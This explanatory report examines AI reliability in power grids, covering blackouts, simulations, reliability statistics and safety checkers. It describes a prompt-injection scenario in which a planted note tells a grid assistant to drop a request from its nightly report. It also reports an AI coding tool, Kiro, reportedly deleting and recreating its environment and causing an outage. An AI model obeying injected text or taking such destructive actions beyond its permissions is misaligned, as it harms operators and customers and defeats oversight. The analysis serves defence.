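**Invented facts.** When the researchers removed the governance layer and asked for data that did not exist, the model made up values in all 30 runs. According to Khuhro, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has found that language models also invent categories of grid data. Retrieval helps by giving the model real documents, but the model may still misread a passage or cite a real procedure for something that isn't in it.

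How the model receives its data also matters. When the layer's summaries and its final check on numbers were both switched off but the other controls stayed on, 6.8% of answers to numerical tasks contained unsupported figures. Even the full system protects only the numbers, because the model still writes the text around them. It could correctly report that a line is at 97% of its limit and then call that comfortable.

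A language model can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the model uses when it chooses words. When the researchers raised it from 0 to 0.7, the share of correct tool choices fell from 96.8% to 91.9%. Setting it to zero reduces the variation but does not guarantee identical answers. The main test ran each task five times at zero, so a task that always failed would have added five failures. Only three proposals had a missing line, so at least one task must have failed in some runs and succeeded in others.

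A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so one correct answer is much weaker evidence that the next will be correct than it would be for a conventional program, which usually gives the same result for the same input. Testers need to repeat each question and report the worst answers as well as the average.

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it is reading as text, and it may not keep them apart. A sentence in a document can then work as a command, a problem security researchers call prompt injection. Genie reads free-form notes that outside companies send with their requests. An attacker with access to one of those companies could add a note telling Genie to leave the request out of its nightly report.

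During the attacks in the Greek test, the model tried to use unlisted tools 15 times, and the layer blocked every attempt. But only one of the 14 attack tasks hid instructions in the descriptions of grid equipment, and real attackers would keep trying new wording. The layer would also be less useful against the attack on the nightly report, because the model can leave requests out without using an unlisted tool. Ordinary software could reduce that risk by comparing the requests received with those in the report.

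If a utility uses a language model through a supplier's online service, the supplier may replace the model without the utility noticing. The new version may be better in general but worse at the utility's task. Mylonas and colleagues tested four models with the same instructions, and the smallest did best, choosing the correct tool 96.8% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the lowest-scoring model. This was probably because they had developed the instructions with the smallest model.

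That difference is only six runs out of 186, which could be due to chance. A utility that repeated a test of this size after an update might therefore miss a small decline. The governance layer's rules held with all four models, so a change of model is less dangerous when separate software enforces the limits.

A utility can prevent unannounced changes to a language model by running a fixed version on its own computers, as the Greek team did. It then has to test each new version on its tasks before updating, keep the old one ready in case the new one performs worse, and decide when to update.

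## How failures spread, from the 2003 blackout to many AI users on one grid

No official investigation appears to have blamed a blackout on machine learning. The closest match in public records of AI incidents is the OECD's *AI Data Centers Cause Power Grid Instability and Blackout Risks* (2025), which describes a risk of blackouts from data centres' electricity use, not an actual blackout.

This is only mildly reassuring, because few machine-learning systems have had enough authority to cause a blackout, and investigators would need records of a model's output to show that it had contributed to one. The best evidence on how software failures spread through a grid still comes from failures of conventional software, above all in the North American blackout of 2003.

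### Nearly two hours without alarms

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some places had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to the Ohio utility FirstEnergy.

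Problems on the grid began before FirstEnergy's computers failed. At 13:31 the Eastlake 5 generating unit tripped. FirstEnergy did not check what a further loss would do, and it did not routinely run such checks. At 14:02 a neighbouring utility's line touched a tree and tripped.

That line hardly affected the flows on FirstEnergy's network, but its loss helped to disable the state estimator at MISO, the regional operator. The estimator might have revealed the danger, but it cannot find a solution when its model shows a line in service that is actually out, because the measured flows disagree with the calculated ones. MISO was in effect without its estimator and could not fully identify FirstEnergy's problems until 16:04.

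FirstEnergy's own computers began to fail at 14:14.

| Time | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stops working | Nobody |
| 14:20 | Remote control consoles begin to fail | An IT engineer, through an automatic page |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that briefly tripped at 14:27 | Control room operators, who have no alarm or log of the event |
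| 14:41 | The main server fails and a backup takes over | IT staff |
| 14:54 | The backup fails | IT staff |
| 15:05 | A major FirstEnergy line trips | Nobody in FirstEnergy's control room |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | IT staff, who think they have solved the problem |

The alarm program had stalled while processing a single event. New data piled up behind that event until the program's memory buffers overflowed. The rest of the energy management system mostly kept collecting valid measurements, and operators could still control equipment. They could have searched the screens by hand for signs of trouble if they had known about the fault, but FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system.

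The operators had other clues. Screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds took as long as 59 seconds. Pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines, and the Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed. MISO, neighbouring utilities and FirstEnergy's own field staff phoned to report trouble, but the operators checked these reports against their outdated information and discounted them. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect they had lost their alarms.

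After the line trip at 15:05, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule. In the Task Force's simulations, some further losses would have overloaded lines beyond their emergency ratings. Those overloads disappeared when Eastlake 5 was running, so the danger came from losing both Eastlake 5 and the line. Two more major lines failed by 15:57, and the lower-voltage network around them began to collapse. FirstEnergy had nearly two hours to discover the fault before the main cascade started at 16:05:57. The blackout then spread across the region, and the cascade was over by 16:12.

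### What carries over to machine learning

The backup server couldn't help because it received the same stalled alarm program as the main one. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or shared weakness makes supposedly separate systems fail together.

Suppose each of two servers fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. If one failure in ten comes from software that both servers run, both fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days, or 100 times as often. A more reliable backup computer would hardly help if it ran the same software.

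Machine learning played no part in the 2003 blackout, and better software would not have fixed the failure to trim trees near power lines. But the alarm program failed without warning operators, and learned systems can do the same. The alarm program at least left clues, because it stopped producing output. A model that no longer matches the grid keeps producing plausible numbers, so operators have even less reason to suspect it.

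A simple safeguard would have exposed the fault in 2003. A program could send a test alarm every minute, and a separate device could sound a buzzer if the alarm did not arrive. This check would not catch a bad forecast, which still arrives on time. To catch that, someone has to compare the forecast with what then happens on the grid.

The restart at 15:08 did not restore the alarms, but diagnostics showed that every expected process was running, and the IT staff did not ask the operators whether the alarms had come back. Similarly, checking that a forecasting service is online does not show whether its forecasts are accurate.

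The cause of a software failure would probably be harder to find in a learned system. In the blackout, a bug in GE Energy's XA/21 control software made the alarm program fail. Investigators found that viruses had nothing to do with the blackout, though some people had at first suspected a computer worm (The Register, 2004). According to The Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout*, FirstEnergy said that the bug had never appeared before that day and that finding it took weeks of work on millions of lines of code and data. A neural network may have no faulty line of code to find. Developers can retrain it, but they must then test the new version from the beginning.

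A machine learning model trained on normal control room activity might have detected the missing alarms, but a fixed rule such as "warn the operator after 20 minutes without an alarm" could have done the same.

### Voltage control in the Iberian blackout

Too little automation contributed to the blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, their entire demand at the time. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the work of 49 experts from grid operators, regulators and regional coordination centres, attributes the blackout to several interacting factors and does not include AI among them.

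The main problem was high voltage. Many generators absorb reactive power, which holds voltage down. When voltage rose too far, some generators disconnected and stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Lightly loaded lines also raised the voltage.

Spain's grid had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, but staff switched them by hand. Earlier that day, staff had disconnected reactors because voltage fell as power flows swung back and forth. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. The grid lost 355 MW of generation at 12:32:57 and another 1,655 MW within 20 seconds. The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected by 12:33:21, only 24 seconds after the first of these losses.

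Many wind and solar plants did not automatically help control voltage because they ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in proportion to active power. For example, if such a plant absorbs 20 units of reactive power at full output, it absorbs only 10 at half output, even if the voltage is already too high. Industry associations point out in a statement published by Strategic Energy (2025) that the law did not allow renewable plants to take part in voltage control at the time.

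The grid's owner and the generators disagree about responsibility. The Spanish system operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argues that its reactors worked correctly and could not replace the dynamic control that certain generators were required to provide. The expert panel found that some conventional generators fell short of the reactive power requirements. But those requirements did not specify how quickly a generator should respond, and generators faced no financial penalty for missing them. pv magazine reports that the panel also found operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators supplied.

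The existing automatic defences were designed for a different emergency. Spain and Portugal automatically disconnected customers, which helps when generation is short and frequency is falling. But disconnecting customers also reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise voltage, so it could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Fixed rules, like learned models, can fail in conditions their designers did not anticipate.

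The panel recommends updating these defence plans to handle fast voltage changes and improving the dynamic voltage control that generators provide. It says the solutions are already technically feasible, so the blackout is a weak argument for machine learning. An agent like Grid Mind, which acted every five minutes, would have been too slow for the last 24 seconds. It might have helped earlier, because the first significant voltage variations began at 10:30. Automatic reactor switching and a display of the missing reactive power might also have helped, and both would be much easier to test than the agent.

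### Amazon's coding tool

In December 2025, an AI tool reportedly caused an outage in cloud computing, not on a grid. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let a coding tool called Kiro make changes to a system. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. They said the outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China.

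Amazon disputes this account of the cause. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, a spokesperson called the event "brief" and blamed a user error, misconfigured access controls. Amazon also said that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the mistake, but says that an AI agent made it in this case.

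The two sides agree more about what allowed the outage than about whether to blame AI. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as their users. They also said engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but not in this case or in a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon said the second incident did not affect any service that customers use directly.

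Amazon's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Access controls limit the damage from a bad action, but according to the Financial Times, Kiro chose the action. The evidence is much weaker than for the two blackouts, because it consists of accounts from anonymous sources and Amazon's denial, with no independent inquiry. Utilities can still learn from the case by giving AI tools their own, narrower permissions instead of those of the engineers using them.

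A much larger AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took many companies' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT. These companies had little in common except their cloud provider. A grid operator could create a similar common-cause failure by running its solar forecast, demand forecast and outage assistant on one cloud service. It could then lose all three at once, along with any fallback hosted in the same place.

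### RAND's simulations of many AI users

Failures can also spread when every system works as designed, because many users react to one another. RAND, an American research institute, simulated an electricity market to explore this possibility. Its paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), adapts an existing model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect other people's results.

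The model has two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and aggregators decide how much demand to serve on behalf of groups of customers. A generator's score falls as its production costs rise, while an aggregator's rises with the value of the electricity its customers use. Both lose points when total generation does not match total demand plus losses on the lines. The whole grid's performance, called social welfare, is the value of consumption minus production costs and the mismatch penalty.

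In each round of the model, one randomly chosen operator changes its decision. The operator usually chooses a high-scoring option but occasionally chooses a poor one. The chance of each option is proportional to exp(T × score), so a higher T makes poor choices rarer. Suppose T is 1 and three options score 0, −1 and −5. An operator that can choose any of them picks the worst about 0.5% of the time. If the operator can choose only options close to its current one, and the worst option is far away, it cannot pick the worst one in that round.

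This difference matters because Tapia and colleagues assumed that operators with AI could consider every option, while those without it could consider only options close to their current decision. They separately tested three other possible advantages of AI: more frequent decisions, more reliable communications, and a higher chance of picking the best option. For each of the four advantages, they tried seven patterns of adoption, with 50 runs of 1,000 rounds per pattern, which makes about 1,400 runs, plus a few sets for comparison. RAND's article for general readers describes them as "thousands of simulations".

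Only the wider choice of options lowered welfare. With more AI users, welfare rose faster towards its best value, which is close to zero on the model's scale, but more runs later fell towards a stable level that the paper prints as "-4.5x10e6", presumably −4.5 million. In the comparison runs without any AI advantage, none that reached this level recovered.

It is hard to say what this seemingly enormous fall would mean on a real grid, because the scale does not measure megawatts or customers without power. A percentage would be meaningless because the best value is about zero. The researchers show in graphs that more runs declined as more operators used AI, but they do not count those runs.

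An operator with many options occasionally makes a large mistake. The next operator may not correct it, because it is the wrong kind of operator, can make only small changes, or makes a mistake of its own. Operators with few options steady the grid because their mistakes are smaller and others can easily correct them. In the simulation, operators without AI can't make large enough changes to compensate for the others' unexpected moves. RAND's article says they struggled to make sense of those moves, but the simulated operators don't interpret anything.

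There are good reasons to doubt that a real grid would behave this way. In the original model, every operator could consider every option. The researchers call this original behaviour "AI", and their main change was to restrict the operators without it. They also could not fully reproduce the original results. The earlier study found one stable outcome, whereas they found two, that low one and the much better one near zero. They acknowledge that their starting conditions or settings could explain the difference. The working paper has not been peer-reviewed.

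The model also leaves out the main ways a grid fails and recovers. It has no overloaded lines or cascades, and no system operator who can instruct several companies at once. Tapia and colleagues suggest that such a central authority might restore good performance. Real grids already have such an operator, but it can act only if it notices the problem in time, which did not happen in Ohio.

The researchers recommend human oversight, limits on what AI may do, or using it only where mistakes would do little harm. Limits had a drawback in their simulations. When they restricted AI users to nearby options as well, welfare settled at about −970,000, far better than the low level but much worse than the average of roughly −15,000 in the runs with only a few unrestricted AI users. They expect looser limits might do better. The simulations therefore support testing different limits but are too abstract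 to set one.

### The benefits of controlling many buildings

A separate RAND study found that widespread AI control could make a grid more secure. The researchers modelled one very cold week in Europe, when the grid struggled to keep homes warm. In their model, AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%.

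A second kind of AI moved demand to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a load of laundry until the evening. It hardly affected prices but improved reserves and prevented sharp changes in demand. AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

These figures come from a model of one unusually difficult week. Doubling the reserve is easier when there is little to begin with, so the gain on a mild day could be much smaller. The result doesn't contradict the game-theory study, which was about operators making independent decisions in a market. But the savings depend on large numbers of buildings cutting demand together when the grid needs it, and equipment coordinated in this way can also go wrong all at once.

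### How a million chargers can act as one

Suppose, for example, that a region has one million electric car chargers that each draw 7 kW when on, and each is on with probability 0.1. Their average demand is 700 MW.

The standard deviation for one charger is 7 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 2.1 kW. If the chargers are independent, the standard deviation of their total is 2.1 kW × √1,000,000, which is only 2.1 MW. Some chargers switch on as others switch off, so the operator sees almost constant demand.

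If each pair of chargers has a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always switch together, the standard deviation of the total is about 210 MW, 100 times as much as with no correlation. The increase is large because the small correlation applies to about 500 billion pairs. For n chargers with a standard deviation of σ each and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the standard deviation of the total is σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)).

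If one charger is on, the chance that the other is on rises from 10% to 10.9%, so an engineer looking at two chargers would hardly notice the correlation. A small trial would not give much warning either.

| Number of chargers | Average demand | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 kW | 21 kW | 30 kW |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 0.21 MW | 2.1 MW |
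| 1,000,000 | 700 MW | 2.1 MW | 210 MW |

If the chargers are independent, the variation shrinks from 30% of average demand for 100 chargers to 0.3% for a million, but with the correlation it never falls below 30%, however many there are. A company that tested 100 chargers and assumed they were independent would badly underestimate how much the demand from a million would vary.

The chargers don't have to communicate for this to happen. Suppose they all respond to the same price forecast, which gives each one a 7% chance of charging on half of all evenings and a 13% chance on the other half. That alone produces a correlation of 0.01, and demand is about 490 MW on half the evenings and 910 MW on the rest.

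The same correlation can also come from a much more dangerous pattern. Suppose every charger has a car plugged in, and a software fault turns them all on in about one half-hour out of 900. The rest of the time, 9.9% of them are on. The average is still 700 MW and the standard deviation is still 210 MW, but in about 19 half-hours a year, demand jumps to 7,000 MW. The extra 6,300 MW is four and a half times the 1,400 MW that Britain loses if the Viking Link trips. Engineers therefore need to consider what could make all the devices act together, as well as the standard deviation.

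Shared models are one cause of simultaneous errors. Suppose ten electricity suppliers each forecast their customers' demand, and each forecast's error has a standard deviation of 100 MW. If the errors are independent, the total error has a standard deviation of 316 MW. If all ten suppliers use the same model and make the same error, that figure rises to 1,000 MW. Shared data can have this effect even with ten different models, because a wrong weather forecast can skew all their demand forecasts in the same direction.

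Price signals can synchronise devices even when all the data are correct. If software in every home finds that electricity will be cheapest at 2 am, all the homes may start charging then and create a new peak. If the price rises in response and they all stop charging, demand drops just as suddenly.

The Iberian blackout showed that small units can behave alike without AI. Household solar panels and other plants below 1 MW disconnected as voltage rose, according to data from one inverter manufacturer. The panels' combined loss changed the flows between the local and national networks, which pushed the voltage up further. ENTSO-E also found that when generators with a fixed power factor changed their output quickly, the voltage could move almost as fast as when staff switched equipment.

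### Random delays and varied suppliers

Random delays are a simple way to stop devices from acting at the same moment. If 300,000 cars are waiting for a low price at midnight, their chargers could add 2,100 MW of demand within seconds. If each charger instead waits a random time of up to 30 minutes, demand rises by about 70 MW a minute, which gives generators time to respond.

Delays slow the rise in demand but don't reduce its final size. If most cars need more than half an hour of charging, demand still reaches nearly 2,100 MW by half past twelve. In an emergency, chargers should stop at once and wait for a random time only before starting again. The random times must also differ between devices, because if every charger runs the same code and produces the same "random" number after a power cut, they will all restart together.

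Using several suppliers reduces the correlation itself. Suppose four companies each control a quarter of the million chargers, and the correlation of 0.01 exists only among chargers from the same company. The standard deviation falls from 210 MW to 105 MW, or to about 66 MW with ten equal companies.

This works only if the suppliers really are different. If the four companies buy the same weather forecast, and this leaves a correlation of 0.005 between chargers from different companies, the standard deviation is 166 MW and most of the benefit is gone. Four brands built on one language model or one cloud service could share a hidden weakness. Variety also gives engineers more systems to test and keep compatible with one another, whereas a single supplier can correct a fault everywhere at once.

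That ability to change everything at once is a risk, and companies can limit it by sending each update to a small group of devices first. They can also cap how much demand one command may change. If separate software limits a company to switching 10,000 chargers a minute, a bad command can change demand by at most 70 MW in the first minute, which gives someone a chance to stop it.

Reserve rules may not account for this kind of risk. Britain bases its backup on the largest single infeed, such as a power station or a cable. A company that can switch 200,000 chargers at once controls 1,400 MW, as much as the Viking Link cable carries, but its software is not a physical component of the grid. A system operator could include those chargers in the same calculation if it knew which devices shared a controller, a model or a source of data. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest,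 Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024) recommends that energy companies tell the regulator when they intend to deploy AI. For this calculation, they would also have to disclose how many megawatts each system can control and which other systems depend on the same software.

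## What it takes to show that a learned system is reliable

The number of megawatts that depend on one piece of software indicates how much damage a failure could do. An operator also needs to know how often the software is likely to fail. The most direct evidence is a record of running without failure, which has to be very long to show that serious failures are rare.

### How much failure-free running is enough

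Suppose an operator wants to claim that a learned voltage controller causes a serious failure no more than once in ten years. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in a time t is e^(−λt). The operator can make the claim with 95% confidence once a controller with exactly that failure rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting through the test:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05) / λ, or about 3 / λ

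For a target of one failure in ten years, λ is 0.1 a year and the test takes 30 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the operator needs about 47 years in total to make the same claim. A good system can also fail the test, because a controller that averages one failure in 100 years has a 26% chance of causing at least one in 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA's Butler and Finelli derive the exponential model of software failure. If software receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). When p is small, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Ktp), so the failure rate λ is K × p. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single failure would take more than a million years on average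 to appear, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Industrial safety functions have less extreme targets, but demonstrating that they meet them still takes a long time. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures for functions that work continuously, and a maximum chance of failure each time they are needed for functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown. The table shows the results of the 95% calculation for the upper limit of each level.

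| Level | Limit for a continuous function | Failure-free running needed | Limit for an occasional function | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 1 in 10 demands | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 342 years | 1 in 100 demands | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,420 years | 1 in 1,000 demands | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,200 years | 1 in 10,000 demands | 29,956 |

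Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about the software and it runs for a time T without failure, the observer should put its chance of lasting a further time t at T / (T + t). After 30 years without failure, that gives a 75% chance of lasting another ten years and a 50% chance of lasting another 30.

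Someone who wants much more confidence in a system than testing can provide must have good reasons for it before the test begins. In one published example, an assessor wants to show that software has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe the claim already, because a thousand hours of testing adds almost no support for it.

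These calculations assume a constant failure rate and test conditions that represent real use. Both assumptions can easily fail on a grid. If a controller fails only in ice storms, its failure rate is zero for most of the year and high on a few nights. Thirty copies running through one mild year count as 30 years of operation, but none of them has been through an ice storm. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses the related problem of how doubt about whether test runs are independent reduces the confidence that a failure-free record can give.

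Systems that receive inputs infrequently are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if software receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a million years of operation could be tested in about 16 months. To support a claim of one bad day in ten years, a model that recommends reserve once a day would have to get through about 11,000 independent days without a bad one. At the same speed, a computer could run those tests in under 20 minutes. Finding that many days of data is harder. The data behind Dynamic Reserve Setting covered 2018 to 2021, fewer than 1,500 days.

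Engineers can also support modest claims about reliability. Three months without a failure is enough for a claim of no more than one failure a month, which may be all an advisory tool needs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, he says, those who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

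### Why each update weakens the record

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the version of the software that the claim is about. For machine learning, reusing test data from earlier versions is probably infeasible, because engineers cannot explain the models well enough. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it may be than the old one.

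Developers often point instead to a failure rate that has fallen over successive versions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that such a trend can include individual updates that made the software worse. Users depend on the latest version, which may be the result of one of those updates.

Reliability also improves more slowly as testing continues, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and repairs, and 1,054 units after 130. Making the software 3.6 times as reliable took nearly 12 times as much testing.

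Learned systems can change much faster than this. The developers in Jiangsu updated their voltage agent twice a week, and ERCOT retrains some of its forecasting models every day. If a model runs for one day without failing and is then replaced, its record supports only the claim that its failure rate is no more than three a day.

The operator could instead test the retraining procedure itself. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development method that starts with no record. After n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). If daily retraining has produced a good model every day for a year, that chance is 366/367, which still implies about one bad model in the following year. Each new model therefore needs its own tests before use, even if the procedure has always worked.

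Researchers on self-driving cars are trying to reuse some of the evidence collected before a car's software or surroundings changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a cautious way to do this when a car drives in the same city in a different season. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes other methods, some of which assume that the new version is an improvement. This is a weak assumption for a retrained grid model, because the operator still needs to find out whether the model has improved.

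Another method in the same paper, "confidence bootstrapping", seems better suited to grids. Developers begin with a small deployment and extend it as the record of safe operation grows. A voltage controller could start at one substation and move to five only after a set period without failure. The early record is short, but a failure then does little damage.

### Replays, simulations and shadow running

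Since nobody can wait 30 years, developers combine several kinds of partial evidence. One kind comes from replaying past events through the new system, which tests it on real measurements, including their noise and gaps. Replay works well for forecasts because the weather does not depend on what the model predicts.

Testing on recorded grid data works less well for a controller. The recording shows how the grid responded to someone else's commands, so once the controller issues a different command, the rest of the recording no longer applies.

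Real events are also scarce. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by a committee of relay engineers, includes an example of a model trained on 3,495 simulated disturbances and tested on 81 real ones. Even if a model makes no errors on 81 independent events, its true error rate could be as high as 3.6%.

Simulation can supply events that are rare in operation. Suppose a controller handles 1,000 different simulated ice storms without failing. With 95% confidence, it fails in no more than 0.3% of such storms. If a storm like this comes once in five years, ice storms should cause a failure no more than about once in 1,700 years. Showing this from real storms alone would take 5,000 years, because it would require 1,000 of them.

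However, this result depends on the simulator, on the estimate of how often storms occur, and on someone having thought of ice storms. Simulating frequency emergencies, no matter how many, would not have revealed the rising voltage behind the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

Shadow running tests a system against some of what simulation leaves out, such as late messages and faulty meters, and lets engineers see whether it keeps up. But the test is short. NESO planned to run Dynamic Reserve Setting beside its old tool for up to a year, and a year without failure would support only a claim of no more than three failures a year. Engineers learn more from counting small errors, which happen often enough to measure.

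Shadow running cannot show how the grid would respond to the system, because nobody carries out its commands. If a voltage controller would have raised a set point at 6 pm, the test does not show what state the grid would have been in at 6.05. It also gives no evidence about whether operators would rely on the system too much.

### Proving the worst case

Engineers can sometimes calculate the worst mistake a neural network can make. Many networks consist of units that are either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that rises in a straight line as its input increases. Once engineers know which units are on, the network is a linear formula, and its largest value is easy to find.

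In a tiny invented example, a network with one such unit sets the output of a power station. Demand can be anything from 1,000 to 2,000 MW. The network's command puts this flow, in megawatts, on a line with a limit of 1,050 MW:

0.5 × demand + 4 × max(0, demand − 1,980)

While the unit is off, the flow never exceeds 990 MW. When it is on, the flow peaks at 1,080 MW at the highest demand, so the worst violation is exactly 30 MW. The line is overloaded only when demand is above about 1,993 MW, in the top 0.7% of its range, so 100 random tests would miss the problem about half the time.

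A neural network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of units switched on and off, far too many to check individually. Optimisation software can rule out large groups of them at once. Venzke, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues used this approach in 2020 on neural networks that predict the cheapest safe output for each power station. For test grids of up to 300 busbars, they obtained guaranteed upper bounds on how far the predictions could violate the grid's operating limits. Some bounds were about ten times the worst violation they found by sampling. The worst violations occurred at the edges of the training range, and training on a wider range reduced them.

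National grids can have thousands of busbars, and the calculation gets harder as the neural network grows. The guarantee also applies only to inputs inside the chosen range and to the equations that represent the grid. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as the more basic weakness of proofs. Better tools can reduce mistakes in a proof, but the real system may still differ from the formal description used in the proof.

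### Inputs that an attacker has changed

A model's failure rate in normal use is a poor guide to its reliability under attack, because an attacker who finds an input that makes the model fail can use it repeatedly, however rarely it would occur by accident. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid as evidence that attackers can use computer access to cause physical harm, and includes a chapter on attacks against machine learning in power systems.

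The fast gradient sign method changes every input slightly in whichever direction increases the model's error most. Suppose a forecast adds up 100 meter readings, each multiplied by 0.5. If every reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 MW, the errors mostly cancel and the forecast's error has a standard deviation of 5 MW. If an attacker raises every reading by 1 MW, the forecast rises by 50 MW. Random noise would almost never produce an error that large, so testing with it would not reveal the weakness.

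Operators already use the state estimator to check whether measurements agree, and it can flag a meter that reports a flow inconsistent with its neighbours. But an attacker who knows the network well can change several readings together so that they still obey the laws of physics. Zografopoulos and colleagues also cover a countermeasure called moving target defence, in which operators make small changes to the grid's settings so that an attacker's knowledge of the network goes out of date.

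Engineers can also use formal methods to calculate the most that a model's output could change if an attacker altered every reading by up to 1%. The calculation does not cover larger changes, or attacks that alter the model itself by adding false data before training.

### A simple controller that can overrule the learned one

The most promising way to reduce the evidence needed is to stop depending on the learned system for safety. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes an arrangement in which a "doer" proposes an action, a "checker" decides whether to allow it, and a fallback takes over if the checker refuses. The doer can be a neural network, while the checker and fallback are simple enough to verify by conventional methods. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes the same idea for cars, where the system that brings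 the vehicle to a safe stop need not use machine learning. Google's cooling control has a similar structure, with local limits and a fallback to ordinary rules.

Adding a checker that blocks dangerous commands changes what engineers have to measure. Suppose a learned voltage controller issues a dangerous command once a month, and the checker misses one in 1,000 of them. A dangerous command then reaches the grid about once every 83 years. Confirming that rate by running the whole system would take about 250 years.

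Testing the controller and the checker separately is much faster. Engineers can show that the controller issues no more than one dangerous command a month, on average, by running it for three months without seeing one. They can show that the checker misses no more than one dangerous command in 1,000 by sending it about 3,000 on a test bench and confirming that it stops them all. Both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence.

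The calculation leaves out common-cause failures. If one dangerous command in 100 comes from a faulty sensor that also misleads the checker, a dangerous command reaches the grid about once in eight years. Littlewood and Strigini report that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. They recommend making safety monitors as independent of the main control system as possible. On a grid, that would mean separate sensors and communication links as well as separate code.

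A checker also needs a safe state to move the grid into, and keeping the old settings is not always safe. If the checker is too cautious, engineers may loosen its limits or switch it off.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) suggests a rule for deciding how much freedom to give a learned system. Each safety requirement needs a signal that engineers can measure, an action agreed in advance and a named person responsible for stepping in. For a voltage controller, engineers might measure spare reactive power and agree to suspend the controller when this reserve falls below a set amount, with the shift manager responsible for stepping in. The paper is conceptual, so it offers a way to organise the evidence but doesn't prove that the rule works.

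### Protection relays as a test case

Protection relays are the hardest place to use machine learning because they can override the control room's software, and a learned relay would replace the layer that protects the grid when other systems fail.

A relay can also fail by not tripping during a fault, which may let equipment burn, or by tripping when there is no fault, which removes a healthy line, possibly when the grid most needs it. Making a relay more sensitive to prevent the first failure usually makes the second more likely.

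Manufacturers test conventional relays under the IEC 60255 series of standards. They use test equipment to feed currents and voltages into the relay, check whether it operates correctly and measure how fast. An outside body then checks that the relay conforms to the standards. This is called type-testing, because tests on samples of a design cover every relay of the same type.

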